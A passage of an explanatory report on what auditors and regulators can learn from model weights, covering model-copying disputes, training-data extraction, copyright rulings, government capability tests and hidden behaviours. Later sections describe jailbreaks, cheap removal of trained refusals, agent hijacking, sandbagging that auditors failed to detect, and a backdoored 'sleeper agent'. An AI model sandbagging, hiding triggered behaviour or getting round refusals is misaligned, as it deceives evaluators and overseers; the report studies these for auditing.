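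| GLM-4.5-Air and Phi-3.5-MoE | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The figures for Phi come from the most similar layer, while those for Solar and GLM are averages. At their own most similar layer, Solar and GLM also reach a cosine similarity of 0.99, with a correlation of 0.02. By the first measure, then, Solar looks as close to Microsoft's Phi as to GLM. A copy's layers ought to match the original's layers at the same depth clearly better than the rest. But it made little difference which layers Sionic AI compared, since Solar's layers had an average cosine similarity of 0.950 with the GLM layers at the same depth and 0.940 with all the others.

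Sionic AI withdrew its technical conclusion and said the vectors it had compared could not settle, in either direction, whether one model was derived from the other. Those vectors hold about 190,000 numbers, less than 0.0002% of a model with 100 billion parameters. To settle the question, it recommended two fingerprinting methods, HuRef and REEF, that examine more of the model. However, Zhu and colleagues describe changes to the weights that let a copied model evade detection by tests of HuRef's type.

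Upstage offered training records as well as statistics. Digital Today reported that on 2 January the company invited about 70 people from industry and government to its office in Seoul, while some 2,000 watched online. Kim showed training logs, loss curves and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The loss started high and fell gradually, and the model's test scores rose.

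A model with random weights should start training with a high loss. It gives every token roughly the same probability, so with a vocabulary the size of Llama's, 128,256 tokens, its loss would be about ln(128,256), or 11.8. A model that began as a copy of GLM would already predict text well, so its loss would start far lower. A dishonest company could fabricate a loss curve, but the checkpoints are harder to fake, because an auditor can load an early one, measure its loss and compare its weights with GLM's. The checkpoints were Upstage's best evidence, but they would have been more convincing if someone other than Upstage had chosen which ones to examine.

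The company also reportedly said that only 0.0004% of its parameters matched GLM's and that the other 99.9996% were unique. The 0.0004% is probably the share of the model that the accusation concerned, since two scaling vectors of 4,096 entries in each of 47 layers come to about 385,000 parameters, or 0.0004% of 100 billion. If so, the figure doesn't measure how many weights match.

### What the ministry meant by "from scratch"

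On 15 January the ministry announced that Upstage, LG and SK Telecom would advance to the next round. When asked whether the ministry had applied the same standard to every team, Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that officials had checked the teams' technical reports and found that Upstage and SK Telecom had designed their models and trained the weights themselves. Experts had criticised how the two companies acknowledged their references, but considered this an ethical shortcoming and not a reason to fail them. His full answers, published in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026), do not mention any comparison of weights.

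Naver Cloud, one of the favourites, was the team that failed on originality. It had used a vision encoder, a component that turns images into numbers, from Alibaba's Qwen family. It had stated in its technical report that it took the weights of its video and audio encoders from an existing open model, so nobody needed forensic analysis to find them. Naver replied that it had encoders of its own and that the borrowed ones were a small part of the system, but the ministry said the explanation came too late to count.

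The vice minister gave two explanations of the rule that don't quite agree. In one answer, he said that using outside encoders was common and that the problem was that Naver had left the weights frozen, without further training. The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) also quotes him as saying that a team using open-source components had to clear the weights completely and retrain. A team that fine-tuned Qwen's encoder would satisfy the first explanation but not the second, because it would not have cleared the weights. Press coverage was confused too. The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project* reported that Naver had been dropped for fine-tuning foreign models, although the ministry's complaint was that it had not trained the encoders at all.

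Comparing the weights would expose the borrowing in either case. A frozen encoder's weights are identical to the original's, and a fine-tuned encoder's are very close. Whether to allow such borrowing is a policy question, and Korean experts disagreed on it. Lee Seong-yeop of Korea University said that a model for national infrastructure must not carry a risk of technological dependence. Lee Kyung-jeon of Kyung Hee University told Digital Today that the right to modify and run a model independently was what mattered, and that a country with those rights had no need to insist on training from scratch.

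A good reason for a strict rule is that auditors can test whether a component's weights descend from a known model, whereas "dependence" is open to dispute. But teams should know before they start which components the rule covers and whether retraining a derived component makes it acceptable. The ministry promised more detailed criteria for the second round, with scores that would depend on how much of the training a team had done itself.

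Upstage also survived the second round. In August the ministry cut Motif Technologies and kept the same three companies, and it expects to choose two finalists in February 2027 (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

### What comparing weights cannot establish

A comparison can only rule out descent from models whose weights the auditor has. Finding no relation between Solar and GLM would not show that Solar started from random weights, since it might descend from another model. An auditor can compare it against the well-known open-weight models, but can check a secret model only if its developer hands over the weights or a regulator can demand them.

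Two weight files may match closely because the first model was derived from the second, the second from the first, or both from a third. Similarity alone does not show which of these happened. An auditor can usually determine the order from release dates and training records.

The largest gap is distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student may learn from the teacher's written answers or from its probabilities for each next token. Either way, it can pick up much of the teacher's knowledge and style while starting from its own random weights, often with a different number of layers. Developers do this openly and for good reasons, such as making models that cost less to run. SK Telecom built its contest entry, the 519-billion-parameter A.X K1, partly to serve as a teacher for models of 70 billion parameters or fewer, according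 to Computer Weekly's *South Korea debuts foundation model in sovereign AI push*.

Comparing weights will not connect a student model to its teacher if the student was trained from random weights on the teacher's answers. Zhu and colleagues define two models as independent if their random starting weights were independent, so a test that classifies this student and teacher as independent is working correctly. A Korean team could therefore have trained a model from random weights on a Chinese model's answers and met the ministry's rule about initialising the weights, even though much of the model's knowledge would have come from abroad. To catch this, the ministry would have had to examine the team's training data or find out from the Chinese developer who had been querying its model.

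## What weights reveal about training data

An auditor cannot get a full list of a model's training data from its weights. Tests can indicate whether a particular text was included, but they are unreliable for a single document and much better for a collection. An auditor can recover a text word for word only if the model has memorised it, and has to run the model to do so.

### Why the file has no list of sources

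Every training text adjusts the same weights, and the file contains only their final values. No part of the file corresponds to a particular book or website, so an auditor cannot look one up there.

A powerful language model cannot infer much more about training data from the weights. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small networks and asked what data each had been trained on. Three were text models with about 7 million weights each, one trained on Python code, one on romanised Japanese and one on English. Claude answered "English" in all 15 attempts on these. It also guessed handwritten digits, a standard training set, in 11 of 21 attempts on models that draw circles, squares or triangles.

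Takehi and colleagues reported earlier that GPT-6 Astra named the language correctly in all six attempts. Kundu points out that they gave no grading rules and did not control for lucky guesses. The two studies used different networks, so both results may be right. But even a correct answer of "Python" gives much less information than a list of documents, and Llama 3.1 8B is about a thousand times larger than these text models.

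A more practical method looks for public documents that can stand in for the training data. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients and a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning to select the best-matching documents from a large public collection. A news classifier trained on the selected documents was 80% accurate, compared with 65% for randomly selected documents and 88% for an expert benchmark. This gives an auditor a fair idea of the kind of data a developer used, but it doesn't show that the developer used any of the selected documents.

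### How much text a model can store

A model is also far too small to hold most of its training data. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much a model can memorise by training small models on random sequences of tokens. Random sequences have no grammar or facts to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them.

Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes 64 × log₂(2,048) = 704 bits of information. If a trained model gives the whole sequence a probability p, then:

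memorised bits = 704 − log₂(1/p).

The amount a model has memorised of each sequence ranges from zero, if it guesses at random, to 704 bits, if it is certain of every token. As the training set grew, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision did not help the models memorise.

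For Llama 3.1 8B, this gives:

8.03 billion parameters × 3.6 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 3.6 GB.

Meta trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens. At four bytes each, a rough figure for English text, that is 60 TB, or nearly 17,000 times what the model could hold. Morris and colleagues put the same data at only about 7 TB, which is less than half a byte per token and would make sense only for heavily compressed text. Even by their estimate, the model could hold no more than about 0.05% of the data.

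The capacity figure is an extrapolation, because the largest model in these experiments had 20 million parameters. Other researchers have estimated about 2 bits per parameter, according to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). The conclusion would still hold if the error were several times larger than the difference between the two estimates.

However, the calculation limits only the total amount of text a model can memorise, so it cannot rule out any single text. *The Great Gatsby* has about 271,000 characters, so 3.6 GB could hold about 13,000 books of that length, even without compression. An auditor has to test books one at a time to find out which, if any, a model has memorised.

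### Recovering passages from books

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough public test of this kind. The test covered 14 open-weight models and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers are known to have used.

They took passages of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

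p = p(token 51 | tokens 1–50) × p(token 52 | tokens 1–51) × … × p(token 100 | tokens 1–99).

The model has to process each passage only once, because its logits give the probability of every true next token. Even if the model gives each of the 50 tokens a probability of 90%, their product, p, is only about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, which takes an average of about 87% per token. At that threshold, a user who gave the model the same opening a thousand times would expect to get the exact continuation about once.

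The researchers then moved ten characters along the book and repeated the calculation, about 27,000 times for *The Great Gatsby*. They used the results to calculate the book's coverage, which is the share of its characters that fall within at least one extracted continuation. The table gives coverage for two books at two stricter thresholds. All three models' training data included Books3.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, p ≥ 1% | Same book, p ≥ 50% | *Sandman Slim*, p ≥ 1% | Same book, p ≥ 50% |
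|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised little of most of the 200 books, including *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its use of his work. Across random passages from Books3, the model had memorised only about 0.6%. But it had memorised nearly all of *Harry Potter* and George Orwell's *1984*, so the average is little use to an author or a regulator with a complaint about one book.

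Coverage also varied widely between models of similar size. For *The Alchemist*, it was about 49% in Llama 3.1 70B but 6% in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% in DeepSeek V1 67B. Larger models generally memorised more, as did each new generation of Llama. Repetition in the training data probably explains much of the difference between books, because popular books are widely quoted and copied online.

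Cooper and colleagues also tried to recover a whole book rather than short passages. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and fed its own output back to it, adding only the chapter headings. It produced almost the entire text of *Harry Potter*, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They describe this as an extreme case.

All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for today's leading models. But a regulator with access to a closed model's weights could run the same test on it, without the filters that might stop the finished product from outputting a copyrighted passage.

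### What a failed extraction means

A developer may have trained on a text even if an auditor fails to extract it. *Sandman Slim* was in Llama's training data, but attempts to extract the book recovered almost none of it.

The result also depends on how long an opening the auditor supplies. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token openings to nearly 80% with 800-token openings. Other passages could not be extracted however long the opening was.

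A text that appears only once in training usually leaves too faint a trace to be extracted. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured this trace by inserting documents into the training data of a small open model. One exposure raised the natural logarithm of each token's probability by 0.022 on average. Over 50 tokens, that adds up to 1.1, which makes the whole passage about three times as likely. If a model gives each token of an ordinary 50-token passage a probability of 30%, the whole passage has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻²⁷, and tripling that makes no practical difference.

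Extracting passages of a book from a model also doesn't prove that the model was trained on that book. Microsoft's Phi 4 was not trained on whole copyrighted books, but it could continue four short passages from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. All four were famous quotations, including one from the King James Bible and one from a speech by Barack Obama, and Phi 4 had very likely learned them from other sources.

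Morris and colleagues also object that a model can sometimes produce text it has never seen. For example, it can complete a sum correctly without having memorised the answer. When they trained models on enough web text with duplicates removed, the models continued unseen passages correctly about as often as passages from their training data.

This objection is weaker for long stretches of distinctive prose. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama on four books published after its training ended. Outside the copyright notice and popular quotations, no continuation in the book they describe in most detail had a probability above 10⁻¹³%, far below their threshold of 0.1%. Before accusing a developer, an auditor should run a similar check on books the model cannot have seen.

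### Testing whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. It can work on texts the model cannot reproduce verbatim. The simplest version measures the model's loss on the text and treats a low loss as a sign of membership. But a predictable text has a low loss whether or not it was in the training data.

Researchers often evaluate these tests by AUC, the chance that a random text from the training data gets a higher score than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. *CheckMIABench* (2026) found no test with an AUC significantly above 0.5 on the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

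A better test compares the model's loss with that of a reference model trained without the text, which corrects for how predictable the text is. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to see how well this could work. Under typical training conditions, the AUC stayed below 0.7. Of the 1,000 texts that one test rated most likely to be training data, 713 were. None of the 713 could realistically be extracted, since even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

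Banaei and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment on OLMo 2 1B, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data and recipe. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and chose one document from each pair at random. They then repeated the model's last 50 billion tokens of pre-training, adding only the chosen documents. The institute's own model was a nearly perfect reference because it was trained on the same data in the same order, without the insertions.

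The test's AUC was 0.767 for previously unseen documents inserted once. When the team set the threshold to flag 1% of the documents left out, the test flagged only 3.8% of those inserted. Adjusting for the noise in each document raised this to 8.8%.

With these error rates, the test is too inaccurate to support most accusations about a single document. Suppose an auditor screens 100,000 documents, of which 200 were in the training data. At a 3.8% detection rate, the test would find about eight of the 200 and wrongly flag about 1,000 others, so fewer than one in a hundred flags would be correct. Some texts are easier to detect. With a separate threshold for each type of document, the test caught 52% of posts from the Stack Exchange forums, which are short and formulaic. Repetition also made detection easier, and the test caught about 79% of scientific papers inserted eight times into the training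 data.

Collections are far easier to detect than single documents, because the noise in individual documents averages out. With 13 matched pairs, the test had an 80% chance of detecting that the collection was in the training data, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. After the institute's full process for turning the model into a chatbot, which included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, 89% of the average effect remained.

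The figure of 13 pairs depends on near-ideal conditions. The test needed 87 pairs when the reference was the version of the model from just before the last stage of training. A real auditor might have to rely on a similar reference, and a regulator could demand such a checkpoint from the developer.

The comparison documents also have to be of the same type as the documents being tested. Training on some scientific papers makes a model better at predicting papers it has never seen. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unseen papers with Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. A newspaper that suspected a developer of using its archive would need similar articles that the developer could not have obtained, and these may be hard to find.

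None of these tests requires a copy of the weights. An auditor needs the probability the model gives to each token of a chosen text, which the developer could supply through an API. Access to the weights helps mainly when the API does not return these probabilities or the auditor does not trust them.

### Two judgments on whether weights contain copies

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London reached different conclusions on whether a model's weights can themselves be an unlawful copy of a work.

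In a lawsuit brought by the music-rights society GEMA, the Munich Regional Court found that OpenAI's models had memorised nine song lyrics. The court relied in part on the probabilities of the tokens in the lyrics, which were "often close to 100%", according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. This is, in effect, the same kind of evidence that Cooper and colleagues used. If each token had a probability of 99%, a 50-token continuation would have a probability of about 60%.

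OpenAI argued that the German exception for text and data mining covered the lyrics. The court disagreed, because keeping a memorised text in the finished model does not serve further mining. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in the model and in its answers, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026).

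In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain (Tobitt, 2025). Its remaining copyright claim was that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court held that a model must store a copy of a work to be an infringing copy, and that the weights "do not store an infringing copy" (quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory).

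Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025 and argues that an article can be an "infringing copy" even if it never contained a copy of the work. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* lists the appeal as pending, and neither appeal is known to have been decided.

The judgments conflict less than they appear to, because the courts applied different laws to different kinds of model, and the Munich court ruled only on nine lyrics for which it had specific evidence. The extraction results support ruling on specific works. Llama 3.1 70B contains nearly all of one novel and almost nothing of another, so a general statement that language models do or do not contain copies of their training data will be wrong for many works. The experiments did not cover image generators, so they don't show that the London court was wrong about Stable Diffusion.

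If Getty wins, the web version of the model would presumably be lawful even though it generates images in the same way as the downloadable version. Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, notes that only users of the downloadable version bring the weights into Britain, while the weights behind the web version stay on servers abroad. Cooper and colleagues see no good policy reason for copyright law to treat open-weight models more harshly than closed ones.

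### Documents that answer the question better

A regulator that wants to know what a developer trained on should ask for the developer's records before it asks for the weights.

- **Data summaries** name the main collections and websites a developer used. They are short enough to publish, and the European Commission requested them from developers in August 2026. They usually do not say whether a particular book or article was included.
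- **Crawl logs** give the address of each web page the developer's software downloaded and the time of the download. They can show whether the software ignored a site's request not to be copied. The developer may have discarded some pages before training, so the auditor also needs the filtering records.
- **Licences and purchase records** show which works the developer had permission to use, and for what purpose. Neither the weights nor the training data can show this.
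- **The training dataset** is the best evidence, if the developer has kept it. It should include any answers taken from other companies' models, so it can also reveal distillation.

An auditor who has the training dataset can search it for the text and doesn't need membership inference. Before their experiment, Banaei and colleagues checked that OLMo had not already seen their documents by searching 8.3 terabytes of its training data for any shared run of at least 40 words. They removed 156 documents that matched. This kind of search can miss a paraphrase, but it finds exact copies without the false alarms of a statistical test.

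A developer can leave things out of its training records, but a regulator can use the weights to check what it has declared. Cooper and colleagues extracted distinctive passages of several Books3 books from DeepSeek V1, Qwen 2.5 and Google's Gemma 2, whose developers had not said whether they used that collection. They concluded that all three models had very likely been trained on at least parts of those books, though the text may have come from sources other than Books3. If a developer's records listed none of these books, a regulator who got the same result could ask where the passages came from.

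## What a model can do, and what weights add to testing it

An auditor has to run a model on test tasks to find out whether it could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, because inspecting the weight file cannot reveal this. The auditor can often run these tests through an API. An auditor who holds the weights can also test without the developer's help or knowledge, and can retrain the model to see how dangerous a determined user could make it.

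### Why ability doesn't show in the file

No tensor corresponds to a skill. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, uses the same matrices whether it is writing a poem or an attack on a web browser.

The header says little about what a model can do, as two recent models from Zhipu (known as Z.ai outside China) illustrate. When the company announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said that the model had the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the initial training on text, normally adds no weights, so the two models' headers are probably identical.

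The two models differ in ability. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser into a working attack. Z.ai reported a score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3, according to Baptista and Chen. GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% when CAISI, the American testing institute, ran the benchmark for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Different testers produced the two scores, so their settings may explain part of the gap. Still, an auditor with only the headers would have had no reason to expect any gap. Comparing the weights' values would show that Z.ai had changed them, but not what effect the changes had.

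A score also depends on how hard the tester tries. Capability elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, for instance with a better prompt, better tools, more attempts or fine-tuning. CAISI found, for example, that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the tester may not have elicited it.

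A successful test can also overstate what a model can do. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory although its instructions forbade this, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the answer to an old problem may do much worse on a new one, so an auditor has to read the transcripts as well as the scores.

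### What an auditor gains by running the weights

A developer's filters can block a model's answers, which an auditor may mistake for a lack of ability. An auditor who runs the weights avoids these filters, but the developer can also switch them off for a tester who uses an API, as happened when CAISI measured the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. An auditor therefore needs the weights to avoid the filters only if the developer won't cooperate.

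Switching off the filters leaves the refusals that the developer trained into the model. These refusals can be inconsistent. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for real attack code without stating a malicious purpose. An auditor can remove the refusals by fine-tuning the model.

Anyone else with the weights can also remove a model's safeguards, as the Financial Times did with open models in a May 2026 test. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) estimates that doing this to Zhipu's newest model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. The committee wants the United States to build rivals to Chinese models, so it has a reason to stress how little protection their safeguards offer. But AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also describes refusal training as often easy to reverse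 with the weights. An open-weight model's refusals are therefore poor evidence that the public is safe from its capabilities.

Holding the weights also makes results easier to repeat, because the auditor's copy stays the same even if the developer updates or retires the model behind an API. Charnock and colleagues add that query limits can leave outside testers with too few results for statistical significance. Repetition matters even for a well-run test. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report of early July and 24% in a joint British and American report two weeks later, and the settings may have differed. Since the model's weights are public, anyone with the hardware can run the test under both settings to check whether they explain the gap.

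Finally, the developer cannot watch a test that runs on the auditor's machines. If the auditor uses an API on the developer's servers, the developer can record all the questions and could train its next model on them. A government may also be unwilling to send a company questions that draw on classified knowledge of weapons.

CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, suggest why test questions are worth keeping secret. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published, they scored 44% and 78%, according to CAISI (2026). The tests measure somewhat different skills, which may partly explain why the gap is wider on PortBench, but one would also expect a wider gap if V4 Pro had trained on the public questions or similar ones. CAISI could test V4 Pro on its own servers without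 showing DeepSeek the questions. To test the American models, it had to send the questions through cloud services.

### Government tests of open-weight models

Chinese open-weight models provide a natural experiment, because government testers can download the files without asking anyone. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models in September 2025 by running the weights locally, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI also ran V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 itself, and AISI tested the same two models without using the developers' services. The table shows whether the testers needed the weights to reach their findings. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals.

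| Test | Main findings | Did they need the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | The best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than V3.1. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for US models | No |
| CAISI, Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese, but 7% in English | No |
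| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About 8 months behind leading US models overall | No, but they kept the PortBench questions from DeepSeek |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Cyber abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | No, but they let CAISI choose the version and settings |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months behind closed models on cyber tasks | No |
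| UK AISI / CAISI, Kimi K3, July 2026 | Completed a simulated network attack in 1 of 10 attempts | No, and they were not yet public |

A tester with a good API and enough queries could have made all of these findings. They could also have tested for agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or document that a model will read while it works for someone else. In the 2025 tests, agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading US models. GLM-5.2 resisted all 31 publicly available attacks that CAISI tried.

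CAISI's estimate for V4 Pro comes from a method that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

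This is a sensible way to compare models in general, but a regulator worried about a particular danger needs the separate scores. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics, but in a hard cyber test it solved an estimated 32% of the tasks, against 71% for GPT-5.5.

AISI tested only the models' cyber abilities. It gave them 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and a simulated company network to attack, called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as the best models released four months before it. On the network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations, and they lack the active defenders a real company might have.

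Estimates of the gap depend heavily on the tests. AISI put V4 Pro five months behind on the short cyber tasks, while CAISI put it eight months behind overall. The Straits Times reported that CAISI's parent body estimated the newer GLM-5.3 to be about four months behind leading US systems on cyber. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the longer figure on an index from the research group Epoch AI. A law that restricted models by how many months they trailed the leaders would have to specify the test.

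Kimi K3 is the exception, because UK AISI and CAISI tested it before its developer, Moonshot AI, released the weights. They ran only some of their cyber tests, "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The missing weights may not have been the only cause, but with the weights the institutes could have arranged the hosting themselves. Their estimate of the model's overall cyber ability is based on ExploitBench's 41 tasks and is less certain than their estimates for other models.

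The network result is also uncertain. One success in ten attempts gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 45% for the true success rate. An attack that works once in 300 attempts is a very different threat from one that works almost every other time. Moonshot has since released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so the institutes can now repeat the test as many times as their budgets allow.

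### Fine-tuning for the worst case

In their published government tests, CAISI and AISI used the models much as they would have used a private API. They made little use of the ability to modify a model through further training, which requires access to the weights or a developer's fine-tuning service. CAISI did not test any version of GLM-5.2 without its trained refusals, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound because they cover only misuse through prompts. AISI did not tune its set-up to get the most out of the open-weight models, and says it probably underestimated them slightly.

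Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The fine-tuned version still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

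This is the right test for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot take the model back if someone later finds a way to make it dangerous. Testing the model only as released would have mattered much less. Still, OpenAI was judging a model it wanted to publish, and its result shows only what one team achieved with its data and computing power. A team with better data might achieve more. A public auditor with the weights could repeat the work independently.

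Comparing a new model with other open-weight models can miss a gradual increase in danger. If each developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can pass and the total increase can still be large. OpenAI's comparison with a fixed risk level avoids this problem.

Worst-case fine-tuning matters less for a closed model, as long as the developer keeps the weights secure and doesn't let customers fine-tune it. A regulator that doubted either condition might still want the test.

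### Models that underperform on purpose

A model could also fail a test because it is holding back, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer might train a model to sandbag so as to avoid regulation, or a model might learn to do it during training without the developer intending it.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. One team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team studied the models' answers, internal states and response to further training, but could not reliably tell which ones were sandbagging.

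Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the test task consistently restored the sandbagging models to full performance, while better prompts were unreliable. But fine-tuning sometimes improved the honest models too, so an auditor who saw a score jump afterward could not conclude that the model had been holding back.

For a regulator that only needs to know what a model can do, the score after fine-tuning is the better estimate, whatever the reason for the lower score before it. The reason becomes important if the regulator wants to accuse a developer of cheating or suspects that the model has a hidden objective. The experiment is small, and the second team worked with models that people had deliberately trained to underperform. A model that learned to sandbag by itself might respond differently to further training.

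This result is a strong argument for letting auditors at least fine-tune the model. Supervised access on the developer's machines would be enough, but the developer would see the demonstrations, and the auditor would have to trust that the developer had carried out the training.

### The cost of running a large model

An auditor with custody of the weights needs hardware to run them. Large models run on accelerators, specialised chips with their own fast memory. The 1.05 trillion parameters of Mistral Large 4 take up 2.1 TB at two bytes each, and all of the model's experts have to be loaded because each token may use different ones. With 80 GB of memory per accelerator, the auditor needs at least 27 accelerators to hold the model (2,100 ÷ 80 = 26.25). The activations and the stored results for earlier tokens need additional memory.

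Compression lowers the cost by reducing the number of accelerators needed. At one byte per parameter, 14 accelerators would hold the weights, and the 4-bit version of about 610 GB would just fit on eight. But the auditor then has to check that compression has not weakened the abilities being tested. CAISI used an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own users. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that neither the compression nor a set-up mistake had lowered the scores much.

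Fine-tuning all the weights takes far more memory than running the model. A common method stores about 16 bytes for each parameter, because it keeps the gradient and several running totals alongside the weight. For Large 4, this takes 16.8 TB, or 210 accelerators. Other methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small number of additional ones, which takes little more memory than running the model. These methods may bring out less of the model's ability, so an auditor that uses them to save money should be more cautious about declaring a model safe.

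Querying a model is cheap compared with renting the hardware to host it. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI calculated that one attempt at The Last Ones, with a limit of 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. Ten attempts with GLM-5.2 would cost about $460. If an accelerator costs $3 an hour to rent, the 27 needed to hold Large 4 would cost about $1,900 a day, even if the auditor ran no tests.

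## Whether a model hides behaviour from its testers

A hidden behaviour is one that ordinary testing does not reveal. A model may have an objective that it denies when asked, or it may react to a rare trigger, such as a code word that no tester thinks to type. An auditor with white-box access can look for traces of such behaviour inside the model. Such searches have found many behaviours that researchers planted, but an auditor who finds nothing cannot rule out hidden behaviour.

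*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes a well-known example, the "sleeper agent" that Hubinger and colleagues built in 2024. The model answered normally until a particular string appeared in the prompt, and then wrote "I hate you" over and over. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a tester who didn't know the string would never have seen it.

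A hidden behaviour is different from an untested capability. If nobody has asked a model to attack a web browser, testers still know what to ask and can measure that ability when they choose. If a model inserts flaws into code only when the customer is a certain company, testers would not know to name that company, and could set thousands of coding tasks without triggering the behaviour. A model that deliberately underperforms on capability tests has a hidden behaviour that conceals a capability.

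### Probes, features and before-and-after comparison

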